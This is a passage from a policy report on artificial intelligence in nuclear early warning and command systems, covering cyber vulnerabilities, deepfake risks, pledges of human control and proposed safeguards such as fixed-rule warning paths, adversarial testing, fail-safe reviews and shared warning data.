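Most published evidence of weak security concerns systems adjacent to the warning chain. Testers using fairly simple tools took control of American weapon systems under development, according to HSToday's report on a 2018 GAO audit. Officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. GAO examined weapon systems in general, so the findings show that military confidence can be misplaced, but not that anyone could have altered a missile warning.

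GAO also criticised cybersecurity at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads. By May 2023 NNSA had not fully implemented any of the recommendations from a 2022 audit. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that NNSA officials told GAO that existing warheads contain little vulnerable computer equipment because they are old. Newer weapons, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more.

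Old equipment has offered some protection in nuclear command as well, because it gives a remote intruder few ways in. One system for managing American missiles and bombers ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, according to HSToday's *Preparing for a Bad Day*. Such equipment can still produce false warnings by itself, as the events of 1980 show.

A section of the U.S. Code, *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system*, requires the heads of STRATCOM and US Cyber Command to assess every year whether the system could keep operating through a cyberattack by Russia, China or others. In January 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* to examine how well the department was reducing the risks to its most exposed systems.

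The public may not learn much from these checks. The inspector general's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) is classified and has no redacted version. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that figures on NC3 performance are also secret, and that outsiders cannot see how the military would assess the reliability of AI or the system's performance under cyberattack.

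The Congressional Research Service describes official concern about cyberattacks on NC3 but cites no case in which an intruder deceived a nuclear warning system. The lack of a cited case is only weak reassurance, because a government that discovered such an intrusion would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and a successful intruder might never be discovered.

### False context for an alarm

Forged information can affect how people judge a warning even if every military network is secure. In the Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, the nuclear security specialist Erin Dumbacher (2025) explains that American officials would try to verify a warning with both secret and public sources. They might look at satellite data on military bases, recent statements by foreign leaders, foreign news and social media. A convincing deepfake (a video, image or recording altered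 or generated to deceive) posted online could therefore become part of the evidence they use.

If forgers falsely convinced officials that there was a severe crisis, the officials would greatly overestimate the danger from an alarm. In the worked example earlier, an alarm had a 1 per cent chance of being real in peacetime and about a 50 per cent chance in a severe crisis. Forgers could also try to make a real attack look harmless. In 1960, Khrushchev's presence in New York helped NORAD officers dismiss a false alarm. A leader's faked public appearance could give officers a bad reason to dismiss a warning of a real attack.

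Dumbacher describes a 2022 deepfake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons, and a 2023 deepfake that led people to believe Vladimir Putin had declared a full mobilisation. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes nuclear weapons why AI regulation can't wait* adds that someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to try to get information from other officials. These cases show that forgers can reach large audiences and target senior officials, but none of them led a government to change the readiness of its nuclear forces.

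A deepfake cannot create a missile track. If a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years, the chance of one occurring during a 30-day fake crisis is only about 0.8 per cent. Dumbacher gives a more plausible example, in which a fake makes an American leader mistake a Russian missile test or a Chinese live-fire exercise for the start of an attack. Tests and exercises are common, and a forger could wait for one.

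Crews would also have little time to look at social media during the three minutes Blair allows for their first assessment. False information is more likely to influence them, and the president, in the days before. Shaw and colleagues' experts worried most about the president. An adversary might try to provoke a mistaken retaliation, cast doubt on reports of a real attack, or persuade the president that American forces were disloyal or not ready. Messages sent privately to a leader or an adviser would be especially hard to expose, because nobody else would see them.

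Reports inside government could also carry false information. The chatbot's report about a Chinese ship in 2026 was an error, not an attack, but a forged document that looked equally official could spread the same way. Dumbacher notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency labels any report with machine-generated content. Such a label would help readers judge genuine reports, but a forger would leave it out.

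Wilde (2025) argues in *Pyrite or Panic?* for relying on institutions rather than digital tools as the backstop against deepfakes. Warning crews have an advantage because they can compare a video with evidence that is much harder to forge. If a clip shows a leader ordering an attack, satellites may show that the bombers have not moved. However, such checks take time, and submarines already at sea might give no visible sign. People who have seen many fakes may also stop believing genuine evidence. In 1995, Norway's notice about its research rocket could have prevented the Russian alarm if it had reached the radar crews, but a crew that received such a notice today would also have to believe it.

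### AI as a defence

Dumbacher wants to keep AI out of nuclear early warning but would allow it in NC3 for cybersecurity, office work and simple tasks such as turning on backup power. AI can search program code for flaws and monitor networks for unusual activity. Attackers can use the same tools, but they may not have the code for a secret system, which its owners can search before putting the system into service. The owners still have to repair the flaws they find, and a quick repair may not work. After the false alarm of 3 June 1980, engineers added a program that failed to stop another false alarm three days later.

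AI could also help crews recognise when an alarm comes from faulty equipment. Agahi describes software that looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings. Such software might have helped in June 1980, when the displays showed thousands of missiles but no satellite or radar had detected any. But a real mass attack would also produce readings unlike any on record, and software trained to treat unusual readings as faults could dismiss it. Comparing sensors with one another would be safer than comparing them only with past readings, since a broken part usually affects one sensor and a large attack should appear on many.

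Edward Geist, a RAND researcher cited by Shaw and colleagues, expects AI to make it easier to put false data into an adversary's systems than to detect it. This is plausible for text and video, which anyone can generate easily. It is less convincing for missile warning, because a forger would have to produce consistent readings of the same moving object on several sensors that the defenders own. The forecast would be more worrying if all the data passed through one fusion program, because an intruder might then need to corrupt only that program.

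## Safeguards and what they cost

Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. They give up little by promising this, since none has said it wants to let a machine decide. The promise rules out the worst form of the speed risk, in which a false alarm leads to an attack before anyone can intervene. It does much less to reduce the risks of opacity and deception, because the person in control may depend on the same software for information.

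### What governments have promised

In August 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, they promised that people would control and be involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This wording seems to cover warnings and advice, since both inform a decision, but the governments did not say which actions are critical or what counts as involvement.

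SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* cites another commitment in the same paper to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". This commitment directly addresses the speed risk but sets no minimum time.

The understanding between Biden and Xi in November 2024 is narrower. They affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but not over whatever informs that decision, and they signed no agreement.

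American law is narrow too. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. That principle applies only after the president has decided, and the section sets policy but does not ban anything. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on a nuclear launch without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

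The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025 in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as well as the launch decision. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The American definition of nuclear command, control and communications includes early warning. China uses the term mainly for command-and-control software, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a later SIPRI report.

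The non-binding resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists six nuclear-armed states among the nine opponents. The other nuclear-armed states abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*.

| State | Most recent known position on human control | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions | Against |
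| Russia | 2026: human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" | Against |
| China | November 2025: people take ultimate responsibility and keep control of weapon systems | Abstained |
| France | 2026: refers back to the joint pledge of 2022 | Against |
| United Kingdom | 2022: the joint pledge, and "human political control" at all times | Against |
| India | February 2026: decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control | Abstained |
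| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and urges others to endorse it | Abstained |
| Israel | No clear public position | Against |
| North Korea | No clear public position | Against |

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised human control, so a vote against the resolution did not necessarily mean support for automated launch. The American promise of 2026 is slightly broader than that of 2022 because it is no longer limited to "critical" actions.

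The Russian statement in the table comes from the country's report to the 2026 NPT review conference. In October 2025, Su and colleagues had written that Russia had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Russia still opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. This objection makes stricter rules harder to negotiate, but it is partly fair, since governments have not agreed on what the terms mean.

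Negotiators at the 2026 conference dropped the language on AI in nuclear command from the draft, after Russia alone had opposed it in earlier versions, InDepthNews reports. The conference still ended without agreement, the third review conference in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. This was apparently because the United States insisted on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

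On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. None of the nine attended the parties' meeting, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB.

### Why the pledges largely leave out warning and advice

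The idea of a human in the loop comes from debates about weapons. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a weapon system has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise each target. A missile-warning classifier does not select or attack targets, so a state could automate its whole warning chain and still truthfully say that a human was in the loop.

Having a human "in the loop" historically meant that a person checked and analysed the information from the command system, dealt with technical faults and made the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. If software takes over the checking, the person is left with only the decision.

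Governments can also agree more easily on human control of the launch decision, which they can all recognise, than on human control of the many small steps that lead up to it. Su and colleagues found that governments had not yet specified which of these steps must stay in human hands. In 2023 the United States tried to include the 2022 nuclear wording in a wider declaration on military AI, but removed it before launching the declaration that November, after consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion".

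No crew could inspect every raw signal, so humans could not control every step in early warning, and a useful pledge of human control would have to name particular steps. For example, a government could promise that no warning of an attack will reach its leader until a person has checked data from two kinds of sensor without relying on the fusion software. Officers could test that promise in an exercise. The check would reduce the risks of opacity and deception, but it could take a minute or more of the time available for the first assessment, and no state has promised it.

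### Keeping one warning path simple

A state could keep one path from sensor to crew free of machine learning. For example, fixed-rule software on separate computers would process the radar data, and crews would see its result beside that of the learned system. An attacker who found a pattern that fooled the classifier would also have to fool the fixed rules, and a crew could trace the fixed-rule result back to particular readings. The second path would not help if the sensor had received a false signal.

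The drawbacks of a second path depend on how crews use it. Suppose the learned system detects 99 per cent of attacks and the fixed rules detect 95 per cent. If a warning required detection by both, and their misses were independent, the state would miss about 6 per cent of attacks. If crews instead called the sensor site whenever the two disagreed, the state would miss fewer attacks but take longer to assess each doubtful warning. Engineers would also have to maintain two sets of software and write new rules whenever the sensors changed.

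No state has announced such a requirement. The United States probably has much of what it would need, because it owns decades of fixed-rule software. NORAD also set a precedent when it switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software after the alarms of June 1980.

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, suggests technical talks on a related safeguard, automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A simple version would be a small fixed-rule program that refused any instruction to raise the readiness of nuclear forces unless a named officer had approved it. This could stop two automated systems from repeatedly reacting to each other. But the program could also fail and block a genuine order, which conflicts with the "always" half of the always/never standard.

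### Testing and reporting

In adversarial testing, a team of specialists tries to fool a system before an enemy does. For early warning, the team would need access to the classifier, realistic sensor data, and permission to try decoys, false radar echoes and corrupted training data. This testing mainly reduces the risk of deception, though it can also reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong features.

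Even a good test result gives limited assurance. If 200 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of attacks of that kind would succeed. But an enemy would not choose attacks at random and might use a method the testers never considered. The testers would also have to repeat the tests after each software update, and the records would be very valuable to a spy.

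Governments have endorsed testing in general terms. More than 60 countries, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, endorsed the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI, which calls for better testing and monitoring. SIPRI found that the Blueprint was the exception among multilateral initiatives on military AI, most of which contain little explicit language on adversarial attacks. A White House memorandum of October 2024 called for rapid testing of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear risks. But testing what a general model might help someone do is different from testing whether a warning classifier can be fooled, and no state has published a standard for testing warning classifiers in this way.

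Incident reporting would help catch errors that tests miss. Crews would report false warnings, software faults and cases in which they overruled a machine, and an independent office would look for patterns. Airlines and air traffic controllers have done this for decades, with some protection for people who report their own mistakes. These reports could reveal all three risks, for example by showing that crews no longer had time to question a score.

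The direct cost is small, but officers may fear for their careers, and a leaked database would show an enemy where the system was weak. NORAD kept no records of computer-generated false reports before June 1980, and outsiders cannot tell how complete its records are now.

### Fail-safe reviews

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams describes a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. She wants every nuclear state to hold reviews that take account of AI.

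Like Shanahan, Williams points out that AI can influence a nuclear decision from outside the command system, so human control alone is not enough. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaved largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. Neither assumption is safe for a learned model. A review of the whole system could find a common-cause failure that tests of separate parts would miss, such as two warning programs making the same error because they were trained on the same faulty simulation.

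The United States has partly adopted the idea. In the early 1990s, an independent commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, reviewed the safeguards against unauthorised or accidental nuclear use. Congress ordered another review in December 2021, covering weapons, command systems and missile warning. The Pentagon has not published the full results. Reviews thirty years apart would miss most changes in software, so reviews designed for AI would have to be much more frequent or continue between major updates.

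Finding reviewers may be the hardest part. According to Williams, the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Anyone who knows both well probably works for the military or one of its suppliers, which makes independence difficult. Reviewers also cannot make a government act on their findings, as GAO's experience with warhead cybersecurity shows.

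### Giving up launch on warning

A state that gave up launch on warning would wait for proof of an attack, such as nuclear explosions, before retaliating. This would reduce the risk from speed more than any software improvement. It would also make opacity and deception less dangerous, because crews would have time to call sensor sites and would learn that a missile track was false when nothing landed.

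The main objection is that slower retaliation could weaken deterrence. If Russia knew that American missiles would stay in their silos, it could plan to destroy them. The United States had about 400 of these missiles in 2025, normally with one warhead each. Planners often assume that an attacker needs two warheads per silo, so Russia would use about 800 warheads to destroy 400. American submarines carried more than 900 warheads, and those at sea would survive and could retaliate. Attacking the silos would therefore still leave Russia much worse off, unless it could also find the submarines or cut off their orders.

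Defenders of launch on warning can reply that deterrence has to work on leaders who are desperate or misinformed, and that the threat of a quick launch adds to such leaders' doubts about attacking. They may also worry that better sensors will expose the submarines. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that proposed missiles on road vehicles for this reason. Mobile missiles would be expensive, but they would address the vulnerability without requiring the president to decide in minutes.

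The United States keeps the option to launch on warning, but some states, such as France, already manage without it. The United Kingdom keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and said in 1998 that the submarines would normally need several days' notice to fire.

Elsewhere the trend is towards faster response. Su and colleagues conclude that states with launch-on-warning postures seem to be growing more committed to them. Some analysts think India is also building the ability to launch on warning. It has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy a long-range warning radar, and it stores some missiles in sealed canisters that let it attach the warheads in advance.

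A state could also make its missiles physically slower to launch, for example by storing the warheads separately. Inspectors could check this. But in a crisis both sides might rush to reattach their warheads, and each might interpret the other's work as preparation for an attack. Changing only the plan, and not the missiles, avoids that race but gives the rival nothing to observe.

A state can also reduce its rival's need to launch quickly. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) cites an NBC News report that the official leading the Pentagon's current nuclear strategy review wants less emphasis on plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a massive strike. If the United States made that change and reduced the weapons it keeps for such a strike, Russia and China would have less reason to fear for their silos. The same official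 reportedly wants more options for regional nuclear war, which could create new dangers.

### Launch notices and shared warning data

Launch notices help with a kind of false alarm that better sensors cannot prevent, one caused by a real but harmless rocket. The sender gives the date, the launch area and usually the expected landing area. A crew that sees a matching track then has an explanation for it.

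Many states already notify each other of missile launches. Since 1988 the United States and Russia have had an agreement to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. When Russia suspended New START, their main arms control treaty, in 2023, it said it would keep to the 1988 agreement. More than 140 countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, which calls for notice of ballistic missile and space launches. China, Pakistan and North Korea have not joined, though China has a separate notification agreement with Russia. India and Pakistan promised in 2005 to give each other three days' notice of ballistic missile tests.

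Announcing launches in advance has minor drawbacks. It reveals part of a state's test schedule, and an attacker could use an announced launch as cover. The larger weakness is that a notice may not reach the warning crew, as happened with Norway's in 1995. Software could now compare each new track with a list of announced launches within seconds. It should show any match to the crew rather than delete the track, because a forged notice could otherwise hide a missile.

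Notices are also useless for missiles fired in war, and the 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles or attacks. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, including at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

Sharing warning data goes further, because it lets each side compare its own sensors with the other's. For about three weeks around New Year 2000, Russian officers monitored missile-warning data alongside Americans in Colorado, in case the date change disrupted their computers. Later that year the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow. It never opened, at first because of disputes over taxes and liability and later because relations worsened. Allies share warning data more easily,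 and the United States, Japan and South Korea began exchanging it in real time on North Korean missiles in December 2023.

If two rival states shared early-warning data, each could check its own warnings against an independent set of sensors. This would help against both faults and deception, since a third party would have to fool both countries' systems at once. But shared data can reveal what a state's sensors fail to detect. A state planning an attack could also send false data, so its rival could use the data to explain an ambiguous track but could not safely rely on them to dismiss signs of a large attack.

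### Crisis links

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963. A 1971 agreement also requires them to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement leaves a gap for software problems. The false alarm of November 1979 arguably fell outside its wording because the alarm arose in a computer and not in the sensors.

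The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, has proposed CATALINK, a communication link that would keep working when ordinary networks failed. Leaders of several nuclear states would use simple devices to exchange short encrypted messages over more than one route. The designs would be open so that each government could inspect the equipment without trusting a rival's supplier. No nuclear state is publicly known to have adopted it.

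Such a link would be most useful during the days of a crisis, when leaders could explain troop movements, expose a deepfake or arrange a ceasefire. It would be less useful in the minutes after an alarm, because an attacker would also deny attacking. Suppose officials put the chance of a real attack at 1 per cent, and assume that an innocent government would send a denial in time in 95 per cent of cases and an attacker in 80 per cent. A denial should then lower their estimate only to about 0.8 per cent. A message that the crew could check, such as the planned course of a research rocket, would be far more useful.

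Countries that have a secure link may still fail to use it. After India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, India took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly, although the two armies had a hotline. Building the equipment may therefore be easier than persuading officers to report an embarrassing mistake while they are still trying to understand it.

### The difficulty of verifying software

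Arms control inspectors have mostly counted visible objects such as missiles, silos and bombers. SIPRI notes that these methods are poorly suited to AI. A state could replace a program soon after inspectors examined it, and a switch from requiring human approval to acting automatically might leave no outward sign. Letting a rival study the software would also show the rival how to fool it, and the NPT limits what nuclear states may share with others.

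In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin made a similar promise when they agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check that the other had changed its missiles' targeting data, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. The agreement improved relations a little but could not have reassured anyone in a crisis.

A government could publish a short cryptographic code calculated from its approved software and later use it to show that the program had not changed. This would prove which program the government had approved, but not that its command centres were running it. States could also observe each other's exercises or exchange descriptions of the steps that people must carry out. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states start by identifying the features of AI systems that they find destabilising, which would require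 less disclosure.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that agreements on AI would be hard to verify and recommends that states limit themselves. This is more realistic than it may sound, because a state that launched on a false alarm would provoke a real missile attack in return. Each state therefore benefits from a simple warning path, rigorous testing and honest incident reports, even if its rival has none of them. The same reasoning applies to giving up launch on warning, but only if a government is confident that enough of its weapons, and the means of sending them orders, would survive an attack.
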